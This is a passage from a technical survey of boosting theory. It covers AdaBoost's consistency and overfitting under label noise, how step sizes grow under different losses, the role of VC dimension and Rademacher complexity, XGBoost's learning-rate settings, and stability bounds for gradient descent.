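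Tests with a signal are more informative. Mease and Wyner ran one with 5,000 examples, five features and a Bayes error of 0.1. AdaBoost with 256-leaf trees fitted every label early on, yet its error averaged 0.105 after 1,000 rounds. The error of the nearest-neighbour rule tends to 0.18 on such data. Another test had only 200 examples and 20 features, five of which mattered. After 1,000 rounds, eight-leaf trees had an error of 0.246 and beat one-split trees in 96 of 100 runs, by 0.031 on average. One-split trees overfitted early, even though the boundary between the two labels was a sum of single-feature functions. When Mease and Wyner removed the label noise, one-split trees did better in 81 of the 100 runs, so the advantage of the larger trees came from how they handled noise.

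Real data give weaker support for this view. Wyner and colleagues trained on 70% of a set of 5,404 recorded vowels, then flipped 100 training labels and trained again.

| method | test error | test error after the flips |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, depth-eight trees | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| random forest | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| nearest neighbour | 10.5% | 12.6% |

AdaBoost's error rose by a little over half as much as the nearest-neighbour rule's, but the increase extended beyond the flipped points.

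### Where running on does harm

The local argument fails with one feature, because the cells lie along a line and every cell contains a training point. An ensemble that fits all the labels must give each cell the label of its own point, which is exactly the nearest-neighbour rule. Wenxin Jiang drew this conclusion in work published between 2000 and 2002. AdaBoost run to the end on one continuous feature is therefore inconsistent when the labels are noisy. At a noise rate of 1/6 its error tends to $2 \times \tfrac16 \times \tfrac56 = 0.278$, the value it reached in the six-point example. In his 2002 paper Jiang supposed that roughly the same would hold with more features, but he did not prove it.

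In another reply to Mease and Wyner, Bickel and Ritov ran AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees on 500 training points that lay on five concentric circles, which is close to a one-dimensional problem. The error fell at first and began to rise after some tens of rounds. By 800 rounds AdaBoost was only slightly better than the nearest-neighbour rule. Stopping at the lowest error on 200 held-out points avoided most of this rise. When they added eight irrelevant features, the overfitting disappeared, and the unstopped run did as well as the stopped one. Mease and Wyner had expected this, since they hold that AdaBoost overfits mainly in problems with very few dimensions.

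Bickel and Ritov then restricted the two useful features to 24 combinations of values, with about 21 training examples for each. The stopped algorithm finished after about two rounds and left each group whole. Without stopping, the algorithm used the irrelevant features to split the groups, and its result fell almost halfway between those of the stopped algorithm and the nearest-neighbour rule. Mease and Wyner accept that discrete data behave very differently and limit their argument to continuous features.

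Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani reran the test with 200 examples and multiplied every step by 0.1. One-split trees then had the lowest error, and with 2,000 examples the advantage of eight-leaf trees disappeared even without the smaller steps. Mease and Wyner point out that one-split trees with the smaller steps eventually overfit, so with 200 examples they keep their lead only if training stops before about 600 rounds. Mease and Wyner's preferred method does somewhat worse but doesn't depend on a good stopping time.

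Bennett observed that AdaBoost sometimes converges so slowly that stopping after 1,000 rounds is still early stopping. For 5,000 examples, 1,000 rounds is about $m^{0.81}$, which is within the $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ that Bartlett and Traskin's consistency theorem allows, so such a run is not evidence about boosting indefinitely. With 200 examples, 1,000 rounds is well past the limit. For that case, Bennett gave a different explanation of how one-split trees behave. In one run of 1,000 rounds, AdaBoost used only 158 distinct one-split trees and kept adding weight to them, which left much less to average than with eight-leaf trees, nearly all of which were different from one another.

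The 2008 exchange did not settle whether AdaBoost is consistent when it is run forever on two or more continuous features. In Mease and Wyner's simulations, its error came close to the Bayes error. Bickel and Ritov did not believe it was consistent for any number of features, but conceded that nobody had disproved consistency for more than one.

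## Must the steps be small?

Zhang and Yu's norm argument relies on step-size limits fixed before training, but AdaBoost chooses its steps by line search, so the sample determines how fast the weights grow. The argument can cover AdaBoost only if the line search keeps the steps small without such limits, which depends mainly on the loss.

### How quickly AdaBoost's weights can grow

When the chosen base learner has weighted error $e$, AdaBoost's step size is $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$.

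| weighted error $e$ | step size | empirical risk multiplied by | total step size after four such rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.980 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.866 | 2.20 |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.600 | 4.39 |
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.199 | 9.19 |

Four rounds at an error of 1% give a total step size of about 9.21, which is $\ln m$ for $m = 10{,}000$ examples. The norm theorem's limit under the exponential loss is 4.6. With each step capped at 0.1, boosting would take 92 rounds to reach the same total. If a base learner makes no errors, AdaBoost's step is infinite.

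The steps are large because the empirical risk falls quickly. The four rounds bring it down to 0.0016, so at most 15 of the 10,000 training examples can still be misclassified. Nothing has obviously gone wrong with the classifier, but the complexity term is now too large to be informative. With $R_m(S) = 0.05$, the value used earlier for one-split trees on ten features, the bound on the gap is about 9,000.

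### Squared loss: the steps limit themselves

With the squared loss, a line search keeps the weights under control without any caps. Suppose the base learners output $\pm1$, and let $c$ be the average over the sample of $g(x_i)$ times the residual $y_i - f_k(x_i)$. Expanding the square gives

$$\hat Q(f_k + \alpha g) = \hat Q(f_k) - 2\alpha c + \alpha^2 .$$

The best step is $\alpha = c$, and it lowers the empirical risk by exactly $\alpha^2$. The zero function has a squared loss of 1 on every example, and the risk can't fall below zero, so

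$$\sum_{i<k}\alpha_i^2 = 1 - \hat Q(f_k) \le 1 .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the steps add up to at most $\sqrt k$ after $k$ rounds, so the 1-norm is also at most $\sqrt k$. Mallat and Zhang used the same equality in 1993 to prove that matching pursuit converges.

On the six-point example, boosting with the squared loss picks the same three trees as AdaBoost, with steps of 0.667, 0.333 and 0.444. Their squares add up to 0.753, which leaves an empirical risk of 0.247. The 1-norm is 1.44, under the limit of $\sqrt3 = 1.73$, while AdaBoost's norm after three rounds was 2.23.

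The limit on the sum of the squared steps depends on the outputs being $\pm1$. If a base learner outputs 1 on a small region and 0 elsewhere, a step $\alpha$ lowers the risk by $\alpha^2$ times the share of the sample inside the region. If the region contains only one of the $m$ examples, that share is $1/m$, so the squared steps could add up to as much as $m$.

Zhang and Yu require the caps to have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The finite sum of squared steps meets the second condition, but under a line search the steps may not have an infinite sum. Zhang and Yu therefore define the caps after the steps are chosen, using $|\alpha_j| + 1/(j+1)$ at round $j$. No step exceeds its cap, and the caps meet both conditions, so the empirical risk converges to its infimum.

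### Exponential loss: the bound needs visible noise

The argument extends to any loss with enough curvature. An exact line search ends where the slope is zero, so if the second derivative of $A$ along the step is at least $c$, the step lowers $A$ by at least $c\alpha^2/2$. The squared steps therefore add up to at most $2/c$ times the total decrease in $A$.

For the exponential loss, where $A$ is the logarithm of the empirical risk, the curvature in the direction of a $\pm1$ base learner is $4e(1-e)$, with $e$ its current weighted error. This is 1 for a learner that guesses and only 0.04 for one with an error of 1%. Keeping the curvature away from zero requires ruling out very accurate base learners, which label noise does. Breiman's convergence proof assumed that the probability of the less likely label stayed above some positive constant at every input. For $\pm1$ base learners, Zhang and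 Yu need only the average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over the inputs to be positive, which holds if the labels are noisy on some part of the input space.

If every label has a 1/6 probability of being flipped, their formula gives a curvature of at least 0.28. The squared steps then add up to at most 2.1, and the norm is at most about $1.45\sqrt k$. But this calculation uses the true probabilities, so it describes boosting on the whole distribution. On a training sample with distinct inputs, $p$ is either 0 or 1 at every point, and the lower bound on the curvature becomes zero. The condition can hold on a training sample only if inputs repeat with different labels, as they do when the data has only a few discrete features.

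We can still limit AdaBoost's norm on any sample until it fits all the labels. The factor $2\sqrt{e(1-e)}$ equals $1/\cosh\alpha$, so each round divides the empirical risk by $\cosh\alpha_k$. While at least one training example is misclassified, the risk is at least $1/m$, and the product of all the factors $\cosh\alpha_i$ is therefore at most $m$. For a given number of rounds, the total step size is largest when the steps are equal, which gives

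$$\sum_{i<k}\alpha_i \;\le\; k\,\operatorname{arccosh}\!\big(m^{1/k}\big) \;\approx\; \sqrt{2k\ln m}$$

when $k$ is much larger than $\ln m$. For 10,000 examples this is 12 after four rounds and 44 after 100. So the line search does slow the growth of the norm to about $\sqrt k$, with no assumption about noise, but that is still too fast for the exponential loss.

### Logistic loss: the flat tail

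The logistic loss has the opposite problem. It allows a norm of nearly $\sqrt m$, but a line search can take very large steps because the loss is almost a straight line for confident mistakes, so a large loss no longer guarantees curvature. At $y f(x) = -10$, the logistic loss is 10 and its second derivative is 0.000045. The squared loss there is 121 and its second derivative is 2, while the exponential loss and its second derivative are both about 22,000.

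Suppose an ensemble on 100 examples is right on 99 of them with outputs of size 10 and wrong on the last with an output of size 30. Its empirical risk is 0.30, less than half the starting value of 0.69, so a proof can't exclude this case just because the risk never rises. Suppose the next base learner is right on the misclassified example and on 49 of the others. As the step grows, the loss on the misclassified example falls at a rate of almost 1, while the losses on the 50 examples that the new learner gets wrong barely rise until their outputs have dropped to about 4. The line search therefore takes a step of 6.1, which lowers the risk by only 0.05. With the squared loss and $\pm1$ base learners, a step of 6.1 would have to lower the risk by 37.

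Zhang and Yu could not bound the sum of squared steps for this loss. They believed that boosting may fail to converge when that sum is infinite, though they had no example. Bartlett and Traskin had the same problem in 2007. They bounded the curvature below by the empirical risk divided by $m$, but noted that this is too weak to use because the resulting bound on the sum of squared steps grows in proportion to the sample size. Even this lower bound seems too high, since in the example above it would be 0.003, while the actual curvature is 0.000045.

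Telgarsky closed this gap in 2013 by showing that noise in the distribution creates curvature on the sample too, as long as the ensemble's norm is not too large. When the lowest possible logistic risk is positive, the distribution can be reweighted so that every base learner does no better than guessing. For example, if each label is flipped with probability 0.1, correct labels get weight 0.1 and flipped labels get weight 0.9, so the two groups have equal total weight at every input. The balance carries over to weighted sums of base learners, so an ensemble with large correct outputs must also have large wrong ones. The logistic loss on a wrong output is at least the size of that output, and the empirical risk never exceeds its starting value. A fixed share of the examples must therefore have moderate outputs, where the loss is curved.

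On a finite sample the balance is only approximate, because a complicated enough ensemble can fit the flipped labels, and then nothing keeps its norm small. But for ensembles of norm at most $C$, the imbalance is at most of order $C\sqrt{\ln m/m}$. If the norm after $k$ rounds is at most a constant times $\sqrt k$, the imbalance after $m^a$ rounds tends to zero as $m$ grows, for any $a$ below 1. A small imbalance in turn guarantees the curvature that keeps the norm within this limit. The steps then satisfy both of Zhang and Yu's conditions, so their convergence argument applies.

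Combining these limits on the norm with the growth that each loss tolerates shows how long the norm argument lets a line search run.

| loss | norm must stay below | norm after $k$ rounds of line search | rounds allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared | $m^{1/4}$ | $\sqrt k$ | fewer than order $m^{1/2}$ |
| exponential, noise visible in the sample | $\tfrac12\ln m$ | constant times $\sqrt k$ | order $(\ln m)^2$ |
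| logistic, noisy distribution | $m^{1/2}$ | constant times $\sqrt k$ | fewer than order $m$ |

For 10,000 examples, the limit for the squared loss is around 100 rounds. For the exponential loss with one label in six flipped, the limit is 10 rounds, and it rises only to 22 with a million examples. Counting base learners allows $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ rounds for both losses, so it works far better for AdaBoost. For the logistic loss, the two approaches allow about the same number of rounds.

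For the logistic loss, however, Telgarsky's formula multiplies $\sqrt k$ by a number with hundreds of digits when label noise is 10%, because it uses the curvature of the loss at outputs in the thousands. The theorem requires a sample large enough to offset this constant, so it proves consistency but doesn't give a realistic bound on the norm. Its rate for noisy labels is a power of $m$ with an unknown exponent that depends on the distribution and the base class. Telgarsky suspects that the optimisation half of the proof is the weak point and can be improved.

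### What shrinking the steps does in practice

People who used boosting had found that small steps work better long before the theory was complete. In *Greedy Function Approximation*, Friedman (2001) multiplied each update by a learning rate between 0 and 1 after the line search. This shrinks every step by the same proportion but sets no upper limit on step size. His experiments used 5,000 examples with ten features, a randomly generated target function and 11-leaf trees, and ran for up to 1,000 rounds. For the squared loss, he added noise with half the strength of the signal. For the logistic loss, the label was $+1$ wherever the target exceeded its median, so there was no label noise.

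| learning rate | squared loss: best round | error relative to a constant | rate × best round | logistic loss: best round | twice the logistic loss | lowest classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 | 0.48 | 15 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 0.40 | 22 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.106 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 0.34 | 19 | 310 | 0.46 | 0.099 |
| 0.125 | 146 | 0.32 | 18 | 570 | 0.45 | 0.098 |
| 0.06 | 326 | 0.32 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.094 |
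| 0.03 | 855 | 0.32 | 26 | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.097 |

With the squared loss, the product of the learning rate and the best number of rounds stayed between 15 and 26 as the learning rate fell by a factor of 33. That fits the idea that boosting should stop at a certain total step size, although the product measures that total only roughly, because the line search takes steps of different sizes. With the logistic loss, the product rose from 20 to about 75. For the two smallest rates, the best round was the last one run, so we can't tell where the optimum lies.

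The error, though, fell by a third when the learning rate dropped from 1 to 0.125, even though the product was almost the same. A bound that contains only the total step size can't explain this improvement. But Zhang and Yu's bound on the optimisation shortfall also tightens with smaller caps, and they present this as a theoretical justification for Friedman's finding.

A smaller norm is probably not the whole explanation for why small steps help. Friedman also tried training at full step size and then scaling down the finished ensemble. This can reduce the norm by any amount, but it brought at best a marginal improvement. Shrinking each step during training changes the residuals that the next tree has to fit, so small steps lead to a different ensemble. Friedman called the reason small steps work a "mystery" that was still under investigation.

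In a smaller experiment, Zhang and Yu found hardly any difference between large and small steps. They boosted one-split functions on 100 examples with a single feature, using the squared loss, and compared an exact line search with several constant caps. The error curves looked much alike when plotted against the sum of the steps taken. This suggests that a line search is faster but not harmful, and should stop after fewer rounds.

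The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Zhang and Yu used one feature and one-split functions, so there were few ways to fit the data and a poor step was easy to correct. Friedman used ten features and eleven-leaf trees, so an early tree taken at full strength could set the ensemble's shape in a way that later trees had to undo. Zhang and Yu also tested only the squared loss, whose curvature doesn't vanish, which makes it the loss least likely to show a problem with large steps.

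### Learning rates in current software

Current boosting libraries shrink the steps by default. XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, has a default learning rate (eta) of 0.3. Its documentation describes eta as a way to prevent overfitting and leaves the number of rounds as a separate choice. In the documentation of scikit-learn, another popular library, the example *Gradient Boosting regularization* reports that a learning rate below 1 improves performance considerably, and that training each tree on a random part of the data usually does poorly unless the steps are also shrunk.

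Friedman advised making the number of rounds as large as is convenient, then adjusting the learning rate until the error on held-out data reaches its minimum close to the last round. The held-out error then effectively determines the total step size, and the computing budget determines how finely to divide it. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the training time, and Friedman's squared-loss error stopped improving once the learning rate fell below 0.125.

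XGBoost also offers a true step cap, off by default, which limits the value that each leaf of a tree can output. According to the documentation, the cap is usually unnecessary, but setting it between 1 and 10 might help in logistic regression when one class is very rare. This is a practical form of the flat-tail problem. XGBoost sets a leaf's value to the slope of the loss divided by the sum of its curvature and a penalty, which is 1 by default. If a leaf has 200 examples of the rare class, and the current ensemble gives each a probability of 0.01, the slope adds up to 198 and the curvature to 1.98, so the leaf's value is about 66. Even with a learning rate of 0.3, the output for these examples rises by about 20, although a rise of 5 would be enough to move the probability above one half.

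Another XGBoost setting prevents any split that would create a leaf with a total curvature below 1. With half as many examples, the leaf above would have a curvature of 0.99, so XGBoost wouldn't create it. Unlike Zhang and Yu's caps, none of these settings gives a limit on the norm that can be computed before training. But they restrict steps where the loss is nearly flat, which is where the proofs for the logistic loss were difficult.

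### Gradient descent with steps above the usual limit

The norm bound for gradient descent assumed a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/L$, which is 4 for the logistic loss with inputs of at most unit length. The loss is certain to fall at each step only if $\eta$ is below $2/L$, or 8. Since 2024, several papers have shown that much larger steps can speed up training. Most assume that some weight vector classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least $\gamma$, here measured relative to the vector's Euclidean length.

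With a large step size the loss goes up and down at first, but once it drops below $1/\eta$, it falls steadily from then on. The older bound on the length of the unstable phase grew in proportion to $\eta$. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that it grows only like a power of $\ln\eta$. To bring the training loss down to $\epsilon$, the guarantees for fixed data are as follows:

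- with $\eta$ below 8, about $1/\epsilon$ steps
- with $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, about $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ steps, by the older analysis
- with $\eta = 1/\epsilon$, of order $(\ln\frac1\epsilon)^p$ steps, by the new one

The exponent $p$ depends on the margin and the number of dimensions the data span, and it can be large. With a margin of 0.1 and ten dimensions, $p$ is 37. At a step size of one million, $(\ln\eta)^{37}$ is about $10^{42}$, while the older bound is 6 billion steps, so the new bound is better only for step sizes far beyond any practical value. Gong and Li acknowledge that their bounds aren't tight, and they claim nothing for moderate step sizes.

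Stronger results exist for special cases. For data in two dimensions, *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that the length of the unstable phase does not depend on the step size. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) gives a similar result for more than two classes. If the step size adapts to the current loss, about $1/\gamma^2$ steps are enough for any accuracy. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that no method that uses only gradients can guarantee fewer, apart from constant factors.

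These theorems concern the training loss. Large steps break the link between training time and the length of the weights, so arguments based on that length do not help here. At $w = 0$ the logistic gradient is half the average of $-y_i x_i$, so the first step gives $w$ a length of at least $\eta\gamma/2$. For $\eta = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, that is 500, while the earlier formula $\sqrt{2\eta T\ln 2}$ gives only 118 after one step.

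However, the predicted labels depend only on the direction of $w$, so a long weight vector may still classify well. When the outputs are huge, the gradient gives almost no weight to the examples that $w$ gets right and nearly full weight to those it gets wrong. Gradient descent then behaves like the perceptron, which corrects its weights using only the misclassified examples. This is fast if the labels are clean. But if there are more features than examples, noisy labels are separable too, as in the study by Wu and colleagues, and large steps would quickly move towards fitting them. In that study, the useful stopping times occur at moderate weight lengths, which a first step of length 500 skips.

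On data that no weight vector separates, gradient descent with large steps may also settle into a cycle and never reach the minimum. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that this can happen even when the step size is small enough for convergence from a nearby starting point. Its positive results are for the logistic loss with a penalty on the weights, where the minimum is finite. A line search can't cycle this way, because it never raises the empirical risk. So "large steps" means something different in AdaBoost, where each step is the best one in its direction, and in gradient descent, where a large step can overshoot.

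### What would settle the question

Boosting doesn't need small steps to be consistent under any of the three losses, so consistency no longer distinguishes the two kinds of boosting. How much small steps reduce the risk at a given sample size, and for which problems, is still an open question.

A useful theorem would compare the lowest risk along the path of line-search boosting with the lowest risk along the path of capped boosting, for the same distribution and base class. If the two always differed by at most a constant factor, caps would only make the proof easier. A distribution on which line search had a slower rate, even with the best possible stopping time, would show that caps can improve the rate. We can't settle this from the existing bounds, because they are all upper bounds, and a worse upper bound doesn't imply a worse algorithm.

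It would be easier to run an experiment that repeats Zhang and Yu's comparison using the exponential and logistic losses, noisy labels and trees of several leaves, and plots the risk against the total step size taken. Friedman's results suggest that the curves for different step sizes would differ. If they did, the empirical risk at each total step size could help show whether small steps help by fitting the sample better for the same norm or by choosing different trees.

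## Must the base class have finite VC dimension?

Most consistency proofs for boosting assume that the base class has finite VC dimension, but they use the assumption in different ways. The norm argument uses it only to show that $R_m(S)$ is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt m$, and some base classes of infinite VC dimension also satisfy that bound. Bartlett and Traskin's argument, which counts rounds, uses the VC dimension itself, so their proof can fail after a single round if that dimension is infinite.

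### From VC dimension to Rademacher complexity

The link between the two measures is the covering number $N(r)$. This is the smallest number of functions such that every base learner lies within distance $r$ of one of them, where distance means the root-mean-square difference on the sample. Zhang and Yu use a standard result that holds for every sample size:

$$R_m(S) \;\le\; \frac{C}{\sqrt m}\int_0^\infty \sqrt{\ln N(r)}\;dr .$$

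Here $N(r)$ is the largest covering number over all samples, $C$ is a universal constant, and the zero function counts as a member of $S$. The bound is useful if the integral is finite.

One-split trees on a line show why finite VC dimension keeps the covering number bounded as the sample grows. These trees can label $m$ distinct points in $2m$ ways, but many of the labellings are nearly the same. Two trees that disagree on a share $q$ of the points are $2\sqrt q$ apart, so at radius $r$ one tree covers all those of the same sign whose thresholds are at most $r^2m/4$ points away. Covering the whole class takes about $4/r^2$ trees, or about 16 for $r = 0.5$, however large the sample.

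A class of VC dimension $d$ has a covering number at radius $r$ of at most a constant times a power of $1/r$, with an exponent proportional to $d$. The logarithm of this number grows slowly enough as $r$ shrinks that the integral is finite and of order $\sqrt d$, which gives the bound of order $\sqrt{d/m}$.

The integral can also be finite when the VC dimension is infinite. Even if the integral diverges, $R_m(S)$ may tend to zero, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt m$. Zhang and Yu's main consistency theorem covers this case, because it requires only that $\gamma(\beta)\,\beta R_m(S)$ tend to zero. If $R_m(S)$ shrinks like $m^{-1/4}$, the norm under the logistic loss must grow more slowly than $m^{1/4}$, whereas the limit is $m^{1/2}$ when $R_m(S)$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. With 100 million examples, $m^{1/4}$ is 100 and $m^{1/2}$ is 10,000.

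### A base class that breaks the assumption harmlessly

Take as base learners all functions of norm at most 1 in the space of the kernel $\min(x,x')$, for inputs between 0.1 and 1. Their VC dimension is infinite, like that of the whole space, but their Rademacher complexity is small. The earlier calculation for linear predictors carries over, with $K(x_i,x_i)$ in place of the squared length of $x_i$, and gives

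$$R_m(S) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m K(x_i,x_i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

With 10,000 examples this is at most 0.01, compared with the bound of 0.05 for one-split trees on ten features.

The two measures differ because the VC dimension doesn't account for the size of the outputs. To alternate between $+a$ and $-a$ at 10,000 evenly spaced inputs, a function in this space needs a slope of about $20{,}000a$. A norm of at most 1 therefore limits $a$ to about 0.00005, so the function can match every sign but has almost no correlation with them.

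Sums of these base learners can approximate any continuous function on the interval, and their outputs never exceed 1, so Zhang and Yu's theorem applies. Boosting with step caps and early stopping is therefore consistent for every distribution on the interval, which shows that consistency does not require the base class to have finite VC dimension.

Without step caps, early stopping cannot prevent overfitting with the same base class. A line search may multiply a base learner by any number, so it can turn 10,000 outputs of $\pm0.00005$ into outputs of $\pm1$ by multiplying by 20,000. With the squared loss, boosting would then fit every noisy label in the first round.

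### Fully grown trees

Trees that keep splitting until each leaf holds one training input can fit any labels on distinct inputs, so their Rademacher complexity on such a sample is 1, the maximum. Under the logistic loss, the bound on the generalization gap is then $2\beta$ for any sample size. It goes to zero only if the ensemble's norm does, and then the training loss stays near its starting value.

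We can check whether this failure is real or only a weakness of the bound. Suppose that there is one continuous feature and that noise flips each label with probability 1/6. A fully grown tree fits the sample perfectly in the first round. Every example then has the same loss and the same weight, so the same tree is still a best choice in the next round, and boosting keeps adding to its weight. After a total step size of $\beta$ the ensemble is $\beta$ times one tree, and on a new example the tree disagrees with the label with probability 0.278. The gap between risk and empirical risk is therefore

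$$0.278\,\big[\ln(1+e^{\beta}) - \ln(1+e^{-\beta})\big] \;=\; 0.278\,\beta .$$

The lowest risk at any stopping time is 0.591, at $\beta \approx 0.95$, while the Bayes risk is 0.451, and more data does not reduce this gap. The classification error is 0.278 from the first round on, compared with a Bayes error of 0.167, so early stopping can only make the tree's mistakes less confident.

Interpolating ensembles can do better than this, as Wyner and colleagues argued, but their argument applies only when there are several features and the trees differ from one another.

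### How the VC dimension enters when counting rounds

Bartlett and Traskin's complexity term includes the factor $(d+1)(k+1)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $k$ is the number of rounds, and the constant is the same for every base class. Running 1,000 rounds with a class of VC dimension 2 therefore uses about as much capacity as running 250 rounds with a class of VC dimension 11.

The stopping time $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ does not contain the VC dimension $d$ of the base class, because a fixed $d$ makes no difference in the limit. But $d$ matters if the base class grows with the sample, for example when practitioners use larger trees for larger data sets. The product of $d$ and the number of rounds $k$ must then stay below about $m^{1-\varepsilon}$, so a VC dimension of order $\sqrt m$ allows only about $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ rounds.

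### What "clearly necessary" means

Bartlett and Traskin call both of their assumptions, finite VC dimension and a rich enough span, "clearly necessary". Whether they are necessary depends on the claim and on the distributions it covers.

When the base learners output $\pm1$, the base class must have finite VC dimension for a guarantee to hold at a given sample size under every distribution. If the dimension is infinite, there are arbitrarily large sets of points that the class can label in every way. Under the uniform distribution on such a set, chosen much larger than the sample, nearly all the sampled points are distinct, so $R_m(S)$ is close to 1.

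Da Cunha and colleagues measure what ensembles can express by $n$, the largest number of points on which, however they are labeled, some base learner beats guessing by a fixed edge. They prove that any method that turns such base learners into an accurate classifier needs at least of order $n/\epsilon$ examples to get the error below $\epsilon$ on some distribution. They also prove that $n$ is at most a constant times $d/\gamma^2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the base class and $\gamma$ measures the edge. For every sign pattern on the $n$ points, some base learner has correlation at least $\gamma$ with it, so the Rademacher complexity on those points is at least $\gamma$. It is also at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which gives the bound on $n$. Because $n$ is never below $d$, the two are either both finite or both infinite.

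The VC dimension can still be a poor guide to how much data boosting needs. For base learners that separate the inside of a box from its outside, in a fixed number of dimensions, da Cunha and colleagues show that the required sample size $n$ grows like $1/\gamma$ rather than $1/\gamma^2$, up to logarithms. Høgsgaard's 2026 bound for AdaBoost still uses the VC dimension.

Consistency is a weaker requirement, because the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows. Suppose each base classifier predicts $+1$ inside a convex region of the unit square and $-1$ outside, or the reverse. This class has infinite VC dimension, because for any labelling of points on a circle, the polygon with the $+$ points as vertices contains none of the others. The Rademacher complexity $R_m(S)$ is 1 if the inputs lie on a circle, but it tends to zero as $m$ grows if they are uniform over the square. This is because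 the boundary of a convex region passes through only a small share of the cells of a fine grid, and the class can fit noise freely only in those cells.

The class of all $\pm1$ functions on the whole numbers is a more extreme case. For any single distribution on the whole numbers, $R_m(S)$ tends to zero because the same inputs keep recurring, but no one rate holds for all distributions. With 10,000 examples, $R_m(S)$ is about 0.08 if there are 100 equally likely inputs and above 0.99 if there are a million. So for any fixed schedule on which the norm grows with $m$, some distribution keeps Zhang and Yu's complexity term from vanishing. Finite VC dimension gives one rate for all distributions, which allows a stopping rule that one can state without knowing the distribution.

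Under the rich-span condition, ensembles can approach the lowest exponential risk. Whether it holds depends on both the distribution and the base class. The condition is sufficient for consistency in classification, but for some distributions it is not necessary.

Suppose that there are two features with independent, equally likely signs, and that the label is $+$ with the following probabilities:

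| | second feature positive | second feature negative |
|---|---|---|
| first feature positive | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| first feature negative | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The second feature changes how strongly the first one predicts the label, which a sum of one-split trees can't represent. The sum with the lowest exponential risk ignores the second feature and outputs $\pm0.549$ according to the sign of the first. Its risk is 0.866, while the lowest possible for any function is 0.790. But it gives the more likely label in all four cells, so its classification error equals the Bayes error of 0.25.

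If the label is instead $+$ exactly when the two signs agree, no sum of one-split trees has an error below 0.25, though the Bayes error is zero. Consistency under every distribution therefore requires a base class with a rich span.

### How large should the trees be?

With $\ell$ features, trees with $\ell+1$ leaves are the smallest that have a rich enough span for every distribution. A tree that splits once on each feature can predict $+1$ on a corner-shaped region and $-1$ elsewhere. Adding and subtracting corners gives boxes, and sums of boxes approximate any continuous function. Smaller trees are not enough if, for example, the label is the product of the signs of all $\ell$ features, and each sign is independently positive or negative with equal probability. Every leaf of a tree with at most $\ell$ leaves depends on fewer than $\ell$ features, so the two labels are equally common in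 each leaf.

Larger trees also fit noise better. A tree with $j$ leaves is built by $j-1$ splits, each defined by a leaf, a feature and a threshold. Such trees can therefore produce at most $(j-1)!\,(\ell m)^{j-1}\,2^j$ labellings of $m$ examples, so the bound for finite sets limits $R_m(S)$. The next table uses ten features and 10,000 examples. Its last column gives the largest 1-norm for which the bound on the logistic gap is at most 0.5.

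| leaves | what sums of the trees can represent | bound on $R_m(S)$ | largest norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | sums of single-feature functions | 0.05 | 5 |
| 11 | any continuous function, in the limit | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 21 | the same, with any box as a single tree | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 100 | the same | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| one per example | any labels on the sample | 1 | 0.25 |

A smaller allowed norm is not necessarily a disadvantage, because larger trees may need less weight to represent the same function. Building the indicator of a box in ten dimensions from corners takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ corners with weight one half each, a total weight of 512. A 21-leaf tree can isolate the box, so the indicator needs only weight one half on the tree and one half on the constant function, a total weight of 1. The complexity term depends on the product of the norm and $R_m(S)$, which here falls from about 85 to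 0.24 even though the base class is richer.

A rich span also doesn't guarantee that boosting can learn a function from a realistic sample. When the label is the product of ten signs, the best 11-leaf tree has an error of 0.499, so its correlation with the label is 0.002. With 10,000 examples, a tree unrelated to the label typically has a sample correlation of about 0.01 by chance. Boosting would therefore choose its first trees almost entirely by their fit to noise, even though the span condition holds.

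### A bound that does not measure the base class

All these arguments bound the gap between risk and empirical risk for a whole set of predictors at once. Stability arguments instead bound how much the trained predictor changes when one training example is replaced. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\epsilon$ if replacing any one training example changes its expected loss on any input by at most $\epsilon$. The gap is then at most $\epsilon$ on average, because a training example differs from a new one only in having influenced the training, and swapping the two changes the expected loss by at most $\epsilon$.

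Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, apply this to stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from one randomly chosen example. Suppose that the loss on each example is convex and $L$-smooth in the weights, with gradients of length at most $G$, and that no step size exceeds $2/L$. They prove that after $T$ steps

$$\epsilon \;\le\; \frac{2G^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t .$$

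The proof compares two runs that make the same random choices on samples differing in one example. In most steps both runs draw a shared example, and for a convex, smooth loss and a small enough step size, the same gradient update never moves two weight vectors further apart. With probability $1/m$ at each step, they draw the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most $2\eta_t G$. The expected distance after $T$ steps is therefore at most $\frac{2G}{m}\sum_t\eta_t$, and the loss changes by at most $G$ times the distance.

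The same bound holds for ordinary gradient descent, because replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most $2G/m$. For the logistic loss with inputs of at most unit length, $G$ is 1. With 10,000 examples and a total step size of 100, the gap is at most 0.02, compared with 0.24 from the norm argument. The stability bound is smaller until the total step size reaches about $1.39m$.

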